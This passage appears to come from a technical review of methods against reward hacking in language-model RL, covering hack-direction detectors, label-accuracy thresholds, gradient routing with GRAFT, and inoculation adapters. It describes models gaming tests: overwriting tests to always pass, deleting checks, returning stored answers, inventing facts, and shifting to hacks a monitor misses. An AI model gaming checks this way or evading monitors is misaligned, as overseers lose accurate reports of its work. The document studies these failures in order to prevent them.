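In 2026 an independent researcher tried to detect these hacks with a single direction. The method needs about 20 pairs of programs, each pair containing a hack and a clean solution to the same exercise. Each program has a vector, which can be a hidden state or a gradient. The researcher subtracts the clean program's vector from the hack's and averages the differences over the pairs to get a direction v. A new answer with vector x gets the score x · v, and answers that score above some threshold count as hacks.

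The aim was to choose answers for gradient routing, which confines what flagged answers teach to parameters that developers can later remove. The researcher expected false alarms to do more damage there than missed hacks, and therefore used a variant of F1 that favors precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A detector with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67 on this measure, and one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 0.44. Both have an F1 of 0.53.

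The table shows how well different directions distinguished hacks among Qwen3-4B's own answers. The placebo direction came from pairs of texts about vampires and werewolves.

| Where the vectors come from | Placebo pairs | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | Fitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
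| Inside the adapter | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

No direction built from example pairs scored above 0.45. In gradient space, the hand-written pairs did worse than the vampires, and the model's own pairs did only slightly better. The last column estimates what a single direction could achieve with perfect labels. It is higher for hidden states than for gradients, the opposite of the ranking that Wang and colleagues found on Big-Math. (In the two adapter rows the directions fitted to true labels did worse than the model's own pairs, so the column isn't a strict ceiling, and differences of this size are presumably noisy.)

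This is consistent with the cosine similarity of 0.50 that Li and colleagues measured between the hack gradient and the gradient for correct answers in the same environment. Both gradients were averages over many answers. Two averages can point in clearly different directions even when the individual gradients vary so much that a single answer is hard to classify.

### Vampires, werewolves and injected answers

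An earlier version of the experiment seemed to succeed. The model hacked on 32.3% of test prompts without routing, and on none when the hack direction guided the routing and the removable parameters were deleted afterwards.

The vampire direction, used as a control, also reduced hacking to zero, and even a random direction reduced it to 9.4% (three of 32 prompts).

The explanation is that the researcher had added hacks written by another model. Waiting for Qwen3-4B to discover the hack took more than 40 hours on the available hardware, so for the first 30 steps the researcher added four ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 answers. Qwen3-4B wrote all the other answers. A direction could therefore separate the added hacks from the rest just by separating the two models' writing, which almost any direction derived from text could do. Adding an equal number of genuine solutions from the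 same outside source would have made it harder to mistake a difference in authorship for a difference between hacks and genuine solutions. The scores in the table come from a run without injected answers.

The random-direction control measures how much the procedure achieves regardless of direction. But a few directions account for much of the variation between texts in a model's hidden states, and a direction computed from any pair of topics will tend to align partly with them, while a random direction usually won't. A method can therefore beat random directions comfortably without having found anything specific to hacking. Of the two controls, only a direction computed from an unrelated pair of topics can detect this problem.

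The same test would be useful for a more successful method. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used their shortcut direction, described earlier, to change rewards in an adapted version of the LeetCode environment. For each answer they measured how many standard deviations its shortcut score z lay above the average of its group. If z was positive, they multiplied the answer's reward by

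1 − α × s(z)

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α sets the strength. With α = 2, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The model also solved 12.0% of the test problems without access to the tests, compared with 1.2% after untreated training and 15.2% after training without the loophole.

Wu and Tang describe this as discounting the reward, but at α = 2 it turns the reward negative for every rewarded answer with an above-average shortcut score, including genuine solutions. This is because s(z) is more than one half for positive z, which makes the multiplier negative. A hack that earned 3.5 points and has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average ends up with −1.6. At α = 1 the same hack keeps 0.9 points, which may be why the hacking rate was still 84.0% at that setting.

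The shortcut direction was compared with placebo directions when used as a detector, but not when used as a penalty. Any direction would penalize some answers in every group, so it would be worth measuring the hacking rate with a vampire direction as a placebo penalty at α = 2.

### Why the results may differ

With two clusters, Gradient Fingerprint also classifies answers using one direction and a threshold, because whether an answer is closer to one center or the other depends only on its position along the line between them. Its use of clusters instead of a single direction therefore hardly explains its success.

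The two methods get the direction from different sources. K-means finds it in the answers the model is currently writing, and the inspection then establishes which end corresponds to hacks. Example pairs come from outside, and their hacks may not resemble the ones the model discovers. This difference can't be the whole explanation, however, because the direction fitted to true labels also came from the model's own answers and still reached only 0.57 in gradient space.

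The hacks themselves may matter more. Copying a leaked answer works the same way on every problem, while the LeetCode hacks take many forms and share much of their text with honest programs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors worked better when the differences within the example pairs pointed in similar directions, and were unreliable when the behaviour had no single coherent direction. The study concerns steering rather than detection, but averaging dissimilar hacks should make detection unreliable too.

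The measures aren't comparable either. The LeetCode test used the first saved model that showed both hacks and genuine solutions, when hacks were probably still rare, which makes high precision difficult. A detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 9% of other answers can have an AUC of 0.97, the figure Wu and Tang obtained for their shortcut direction. But if 5% of answers are hacks, about two thirds of its alarms are false. A stricter threshold would help, but it would miss more hacks.

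Running Gradient Fingerprint in the LeetCode environment, with random and placebo directions for comparison, could settle much of this. The negative result comes from one person with one graphics card, so it deserves less weight than a full study, but its controls were better than those in most of the studies with positive results.

### How accurate the labels have to be

Imperfect labels may be good enough for some purposes. *Steering RL Training* compared two ways of using them, penalties and screening, during reinforcement learning in the LeetCode environment, with three runs of each. The penalty subtracted as many points from a flagged answer as a correct solution earns. Screening dropped flagged answers from the update, which removes their gradients from the sum.

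With perfect labels, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both also led to slightly better programming than training without the loophole, though the post doesn't settle why. Some hacking persisted under screening because programs that solved the exercise and also replaced the tests didn't count as hacks. They kept their reward, so replacing the tests became more common even though screening deleted every actual hack. Gradient surgery that removed only the hacks' gradients would have the same problem.

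When some labels were then flipped at random, penalties still suppressed hacking better than screening did, but they also did more damage to programming ability, because GRPO applies a mistaken penalty to the whole answer. When screening drops many answers, the few hacks it misses make up a larger share of what remains, and hacking can become dominant within a few steps.

Wong and colleagues explain the effect of accuracy with a simple calculation. A working hack earns 3.5 points, and a flag costs 3. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time. If the monitor is right with probability a, the average rewards are

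hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 3 × (1 − a) = 3a − 1.45

At 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25, so honesty pays. The two are equal at an accuracy of 82.5%. That threshold would be lower for a model that solved more of the exercises, which fits the finding that easier exercises reduce hacking. (Without any monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, but only six of ten on the easiest.)

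Real monitors don't make random errors, and their results varied a lot. In the 2025 experiments, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states) was right only about 80% of the time during training. Using it as a penalty still kept the hacking rate at 0% in all three runs. Labels with random errors did worse despite being 90% accurate, and one run in three resulted in hacking. A penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave some protection, but the model's programming performance suffered. Haiku was right only about half the time, though it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks.

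In the follow-up, which used ten runs per method and trained for twice as long, most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty ended in hacking. The 2025 probes had also been trained on examples of the same hack, while the new ones were trained on other data, as they would have to be if nobody knew the loophole in advance. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment, it suppressed hacking again. A model can also learn to write hacks that its monitor misses. Gradient Fingerprint wasn't tested against this, because Wang and colleagues filtered the answers only after reinforcement learning had stopped.

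The 2025 comparison also included inoculation prompting, which needs no labels for individual answers. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, then drop this instruction afterwards, hoping that the model will link hacking to the instruction. The method reduced hacking modestly on average, but some models still hacked almost as much as untreated ones. The prompt that reduced hacking the most also lowered programming ability the most.

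Better monitors helped in two other environments. In one, Qwen3-4B earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Improved probes and judges each reduced this by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the incentive. In the other, the model wrote biographies and earned points for detail, so it invented facts. A stronger judge with a lower threshold eliminated the excess invention, but the probe reduced it by only nine percentage points. The probe had detected 68% of the invented biographies in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared after the model had learned to hack.

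## Confining flagged hacks to removable parameters

When a monitor's flags lower the reward, training favors hacks that the monitor misses. Gradient routing uses the flags without changing the reward. The model still learns the flagged hacks at full strength, but only in added parameters that developers delete before release. In the main experiment on reward hacking, the final model solved far more problems than the starting model and hacked less, even though the monitor detected only one of three kinds of hack. Other results were more mixed, and it isn't clear why the method also suppresses hacks that the monitor misses.

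### Separating by location

Gradient routing separates hacks from genuine solutions by where in the network the learning takes place, whereas projection separates them by the direction of their gradients. Suppose a flagged hack has the gradient (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate belongs to a permanent parameter and the second to a removable one. Routing changes the gradient to (0, 0.8).

Confining flagged hacks to removable parameters is technically also a projection, but developers choose the subspace before training, regardless of the angle between hacks and solutions. A flagged hack would not update the permanent parameters even if its gradient were identical to that of a genuine solution. Adam can't restore the hack's direction, because it rescales each parameter separately and the permanent parameters' gradients from the hack are zero.

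Entanglement still has a cost. Genuine solutions usually update both kinds of parameters, so deleting the removable ones can delete part of the skill.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During backpropagation, the method multiplies gradients by chosen factors, usually 0 or 1, which can differ for each training example. The network still uses all of its parameters to produce an output.

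In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and treated the 20% that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. They added neurons to the model, routed the unwanted stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the unwanted stories had labels, this removed more knowledge of forests than training a new model without the labelled stories. But the model also became worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more data.

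Cloud and colleagues proposed an effect they call absorption to explain why deletion also removed what the unlabelled stories had taught. Labelled examples first create features in the removable part, which then help the network predict related examples that have no label. This makes the errors on those examples smaller, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

### Missing labels

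The experiment closest to reward hacking used a 5×5 grid on which an agent could walk to a diamond (the intended goal) or to a ghost. The reward function distinguished the two only in some episodes and rewarded reaching either one in the rest. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts on those squares and seek nearby ghosts on the others.

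Cloud and colleagues gave the network two modules, routed labelled diamond episodes to one and labelled ghost episodes to the other, and then relied on the diamond module. With 5% oversight, this worked about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

Researchers who later reproduced the grid experiment found that early stopping mostly matched gradient routing, though it did slightly worse with 1% oversight. Under ordinary training, the model performed well at first and only later learned to exploit the unlabelled episodes. The researchers set aside some of the labelled episodes, measured performance on them during training, and kept the best saved model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that routing is necessary. But early stopping needs held-out labels that represent the real goal, and a monitor that never recognizes some kinds of hack can't supply them.

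In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the permanent parameters. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove the Spanish. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer.

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage, the leakage, stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest was tiny by current standards.

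When Shilov and colleagues used routing to remove biology from a larger model trained on Wikipedia, learning about other subjects took about 5% more computation.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended a version of the method to models of up to 5 billion parameters. In a separate test with half the labels missing, this version isolated unwanted knowledge better than data filtering did.

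In the Spanish experiment, the researchers chose the missing labels at random, so the unlabelled stories resembled the labelled ones. A monitor's misses are usually systematic, so the hacks it misses may differ from the ones it flags. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

### How GRAFT works

Ward, Hu and colleagues address that question in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), has five steps:

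1. Freeze the original model and add two adapters of equal size to every layer. The retain adapter will stay, and the forget adapter will go. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% more parameters.
2. Have the model answer the training prompts with both adapters switched on. The verifier scores the answers and the monitor flags some of the hacks.
3. Use unflagged answers to update both adapters. Use flagged answers to update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
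4. At the same time, train the model in an anchor environment, which is ideally a similar task without a loophole. Here the forget adapter is off, and only the retain adapter learns.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The flags don't change the reward for the training prompts, so the model gains nothing extra by evading the monitor. Keeping it that way requires doubling the forget adapter's update. Suppose a flagged hack's gradient has length 1 in each adapter. A small step of size η along both gradients would raise the hack's log probability by 2η. If only the forget adapter learns, the increase is η, and doubling its gradient restores 2η. Without the doubling, the flag would act as a mild penalty, because flagged hacks would get half as much reinforcement as unflagged ones.

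The anchor training is needed because the other updates never test the retain adapter by itself, so the retain adapter could come to depend on the forget adapter and fail once developers remove the forget adapter.

### Changes to GRPO and Adam

Routing unbalances GRPO's comparison of answers within a group. The group in the first section has four genuine solutions, four hacks and eight failures, with an average reward of 0.5. If the monitor flags all four hacks, the retain adapter would learn only from the four solutions, weighted +0.5 each, and the eight failures, weighted −0.5 each. These weights add up to −2, so the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Ward and colleagues found that this made the final model less stable.

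GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the average. The average over the other 12 answers is 1/3, so each solution gets +2/3 and each failure −1/3, and the weights add up to zero. Each flagged hack also gets +2/3, but this affects only the forget adapter. (The usual division by the standard deviation still covers the whole group.)

Adam causes a different problem, because it divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's usual size. Suppose a parameter in the forget adapter has a gradient of 1 from flagged hacks at every step. Doubling the gradient also doubles Adam's estimate, so the step is still 2/2 = 1. Similarly, if masking halves the gradients in the retain adapter, Adam scales the steps back up.

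GRAFT therefore bases the estimate on the gradient without routing. In the example, the step becomes 2/1 = 2. Flagged hacks still affect the size of the retain adapter's steps, but they add nothing to the gradient those steps follow.

The researchers first tried LoRA, the most common type of adapter, which adds a correction to an existing weight matrix. Two corrections to the same matrix add up, so if both could take any value, every unflagged answer would give them identical gradients and neither could specialize. GRAFT instead gives each adapter its own neurons, which confined hacking to the forget adapter more effectively than LoRA did.

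### Three hacks and one blind monitor

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B in the *Countdown-Code* environment, where the model fills in an arithmetic expression and returns both the solution file and the test file. It could hack in three ways:

- replace the test with one that always passes
- delete the check that each number appears exactly once
- change the problem to an easier one

The monitor caught every hack of the first kind and none of the others.

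Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were hacks. In the original *Countdown-Code* experiments, this share was enough to make Qwen3-8B hack in most of its answers after further training. In the GRAFT experiment, the starting model hacked in 4.7% of its answers and solved 60.2% of the problems.

After GRAFT, the model hacked in 1.6% of its answers and solved 79.2%, averaged over eight runs. On a version that made hacking impossible, the improvement over the starting model was about 16 percentage points. Before the researchers removed the forget adapter, up to 38% of answers replaced the test. The kinds of hack the monitor couldn't detect never became common, even with both adapters on.

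The comparisons show what the flags contributed:

- **No intervention.** The model replaced the test in most answers. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below that of the starting model.
- **A penalty for flagged answers.** The model stopped replacing the test but deleted the number check in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference.
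- **Two adapters without routing.** Every answer updated both adapters, and the researchers still deleted one at the end. The model solved about as many problems as with GRAFT but hacked in about 22% of its answers.
- **Anchor training alone.** The model didn't learn to hack, but it improved only slightly at the arithmetic task.

The control without routing is the most informative because it differs from GRAFT mainly in how it treats flagged answers. Comparing the two suggests that the added parameters account for the improvement in solving, while routing accounts for most of the reduction in hacking.

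The penalty's failure is more specific to the setup, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail. They don't estimate how common such cases are. In their setup, a developer who saw only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags would probably have judged the penalized model free of hacks. The original *Countdown-Code* experiments used a penalty that covered every kind of hack, which held the hacking rate below 20% while true performance continued to improve.

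Those experiments also tested a simpler remedy, which was to remove all hacks from the demonstrations before training. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems. This requires a reliable check of the demonstrations, but only once. It wouldn't help against hacks that a model discovers by itself.

GRAFT's advantage also disappeared in an easier version of the environment, where only half of the prompts could be hacked. All methods learned the task about equally well, because the other half still rewarded honest solutions. Inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and problem solving, without a monitor during training.

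### Transfer to other coding tests

The original *Countdown-Code* study tested whether hacking carries over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after training on the arithmetic game. The hacks also took a new form. In the game, the model had overwritten the checker, but on HumanEval it mostly wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. (A language model identified these hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.)

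Ward and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval and LeetCode problems, after adapting both to the game's two-file format. The table gives percentages. The LeetCode score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Model | HumanEval solved | HumanEval hacks | LeetCode score | LeetCode hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| No intervention | 44.6 | 29.2 | 19.5 | 62.9 |
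| Penalty for flagged answers | 70.7 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 39.3 |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 67.0 | 8.7 | 27.2 | 39.6 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 68.9 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| Anchor training alone | 75.1 | 0.7 | 46.4 | 8.8 |

Removing the forget adapter returned hacking to roughly its starting level. On LeetCode, the hacks that disappeared were mostly programs that returned stored answers. The arithmetic game had no equivalent hack, so the forget adapter had evidently learned something more general than one trick.

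Anchor training alone did better than GRAFT on both tests. This isn't surprising for LeetCode, since the anchor environment consisted of LeetCode problems. Still, anyone who mainly wanted a model that programs better would have done better to train only on the anchor. GRAFT is useful when a model can learn something from the flawed environment that it can't learn from any clean one.

The transfer was also narrow. The researchers tried five other prompt formats that looked less like the game. In one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them, the model with both adapters returned stored answers 40.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the starting model. In the other four, hacking stayed within about two percentage points of the starting level. Removing the forget adapter in those four could therefore reduce hacking very little, but it lowered task performance by three to seven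 points, apparently because the adapter had learned some useful skill.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1 point. If the question is about color, each different word the answer includes from the list "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1 points. The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". When trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

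In another environment, the model should sort a list of numbers but can earn reward by copying the list unsorted. The monitor misses copies with commas or other symbols between the numbers. Hacking earns nothing on half of the prompts in each environment.

GRAFT produced less hacking than any of the alternatives, greatly reducing both flagged and unflagged hacks. However, a penalty often led to better performance on the intended task. The anchor training here also used the monitor, with a penalty for flagged answers. It took place in the same environment as the rest of the training and made up a fifth of the answers in each batch. So these results reflect both routing and a small amount of penalty training.

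Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting level in a third. But in Countdown-Code, leaving out the anchor made no significant difference. Without it, the model solved 77.8% of the problems and hacked in 0.4% of its answers.

The researchers also made the monitor less reliable by discarding some of its flags at random. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every discard rate they tried. In many cases it still reduced hacking substantially when the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it normally would.

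The method can fail when the monitor detects a different set of hacks. In an addition task with the same four bonus words, the monitor normally detected only "indeed". When the researchers reversed this, so that the monitor detected the other three words and missed "indeed", the finished model hacked in about 60% of its answers. What the forget adapter learned from the flagged hacks evidently didn't cover enough of the unflagged ones. The original division between detected and undetected hacks also favored GRAFT, because the researchers had set up the environments so that ordinary training led mainly to hacks the monitor could detect. They did not tune the division to GRAFT's results, and reversing it in two other environments mostly made no difference.

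The second failure occurred in a harder version of the sorting task. The prompts no longer made it obvious when hacking would be rewarded, so the model copied the list every time. It never produced a sorted list during the main training, so there were no genuine solutions to reinforce. Because GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, it can't push the model back towards the task. A penalty can, and it did slightly better here.

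False alarms are another risk. If the monitor flags a genuine solution, only the forget adapter learns from it, and the developer later deletes that adapter. The tests with a weaker monitor varied how many hacks it missed but not how many genuine solutions it flagged.

Developers don't have to choose only one approach. With several monitors, they could use the most reliable for penalties and the others for routing.

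### Agent tasks with a larger model

In the largest experiment, which used supervised learning, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate frontier models' attempts at command-line tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks, and a random 20% of those hacks were labelled. The researchers updated only the forget adapter on the labelled hacks and updated both adapters on most of the unlabelled data, about 44% of which was hacks. For the anchor, they used a random 1% of the unlabelled data, including any hacks in it.

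They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with and without instructions to look for a way to cheat. With the instructions, the GRAFT model never hacked. The original model hacked on about 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained on data without hacks. The model with two adapters and no routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on data without hacks.

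The model hacked none of the 99 tasks, but its true hacking rate could still be as high as 3%. More importantly, each method had only one training run. It's also debatable whether a model should refuse to cheat when a user explicitly asks it to test a system for weaknesses. The researchers present the result as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency, not as a recommendation.

On ordinary prompts, almost every method, including two adapters without routing, hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks. The model without routing also solved more tasks correctly than the GRAFT model. This experiment therefore doesn't show a benefit from routing in normal use.

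### Why unflagged hacks might disappear

Unflagged hacks keep their reward and update the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious why GRAFT suppresses them. Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms.

If the model already earns the full reward through flagged hacks, training puts little pressure on it to explore other hacks, because they would bring little improvement. This fits the Countdown-Code results, in which undetectable hacks never became common.

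The change to GRPO's average partly counteracts this mechanism. Suppose a group contains 12 flagged hacks, one unflagged hack and three failures. The ordinary average is 13/16, which would give the unflagged hack a weight of about +0.19. GRAFT averages only the four unflagged answers, which gives 1/4 and a weight of +0.75, so the retain adapter learns from the unflagged hack four times as strongly. Protection through less exploration therefore depends on unflagged hacks remaining rare.

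This mechanism also can't explain the results in the supervised experiment, where the training data are fixed, or in the small environments where the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

**Inoculation.** Both adapters are switched on during training. If the forget adapter already makes an unflagged hack likely, the retain adapter has little left to learn from it. For a choice between hacking and not hacking, the gradient of the hack's log probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the hack. This factor falls from 0.99 at p = 0.01 to 0.1 at p = 0.9.

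Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, built a method on this principle. They train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from mixed data. They then discard the first adapter. Across nine supervised experiments, versions of this method gave the best average balance between learning wanted behaviour and avoiding unwanted behaviour, but the margins of error were wide.

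Inoculation adapters can help where inoculation prompting can't. In one experiment, the training answers were in French but encrypted with a cipher that the model couldn't use on request. Because a prompt couldn't elicit the cipher during training, inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning it. With inoculation adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. This result is relevant to hacks that a model can't yet perform when training begins.

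Riché and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting often left hidden triggers. Prompts that resembled the training instruction, or even negated it, could bring back the unwanted behaviour. The simplest version of their adapter method left fewer and weaker triggers. But it needs examples of the unwanted behaviour in advance, whereas GRAFT trains its forget adapter on hacks as they appear.

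**Absorption.** Training on an unflagged hack may mostly strengthen features the forget adapter already has, instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. Absorption sends a larger share of the total update to the forget adapter, unlike inoculation, which makes the total update smaller.

The best evidence for absorption comes from the Spanish experiment. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients that unlabelled examples produced in a trained model, relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text mainly updated the removable parameters, while English text mainly updated the permanent ones. But Spanish updated the permanent parameters only slightly less than English did, and the length of a gradient doesn't measure what the update teaches the model.

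The evidence from GRAFT is weaker. GRAFT did better than inoculation adapters in the supervised experiment, which suggests that a frozen adapter doesn't capture the whole effect, but the comparison used only one run per method. When Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern of gradients in their small environments, the two adapters didn't clearly separate.

GRAFT may work mainly because flagged hacks already earn enough reward that the model doesn't explore others. If so, a new hack that earns more could break the protection. If GRAFT works mainly through absorption, the protection would be more robust, but only against hacks that share features with those the monitor recognizes.

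### Adapters without a monitor

If absorption is strong enough, developers might not need to label individual answers. The independent researcher who had found hack directions too imprecise as classifiers tried using one to set the adapters' starting values instead. One adapter started out pointing along the hack direction and the other pointing the opposite way, and every answer updated both. The researcher hoped that hacking would collect in the adapter that started closer to it.

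In the LeetCode environment, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both adapters active. Resetting the hack adapter to its starting values reduced this to 0.195, a drop of 63%, and the model solved 17.2% of the problems. This result is much weaker than GRAFT's with a monitor, but it required no labels for the model's own answers.

In the control, the researcher swapped the starting directions, so that the reset adapter was the one that had pointed away from hacking. The final model still hacked at a rate of only 0.22 and solved 0.15 of the problems. Much of the reduction in hacking may therefore come from training two adapters and discarding the changes to one, rather than from the starting directions. The researcher did not test two adapters that start from neutral values, a comparison that could settle this.
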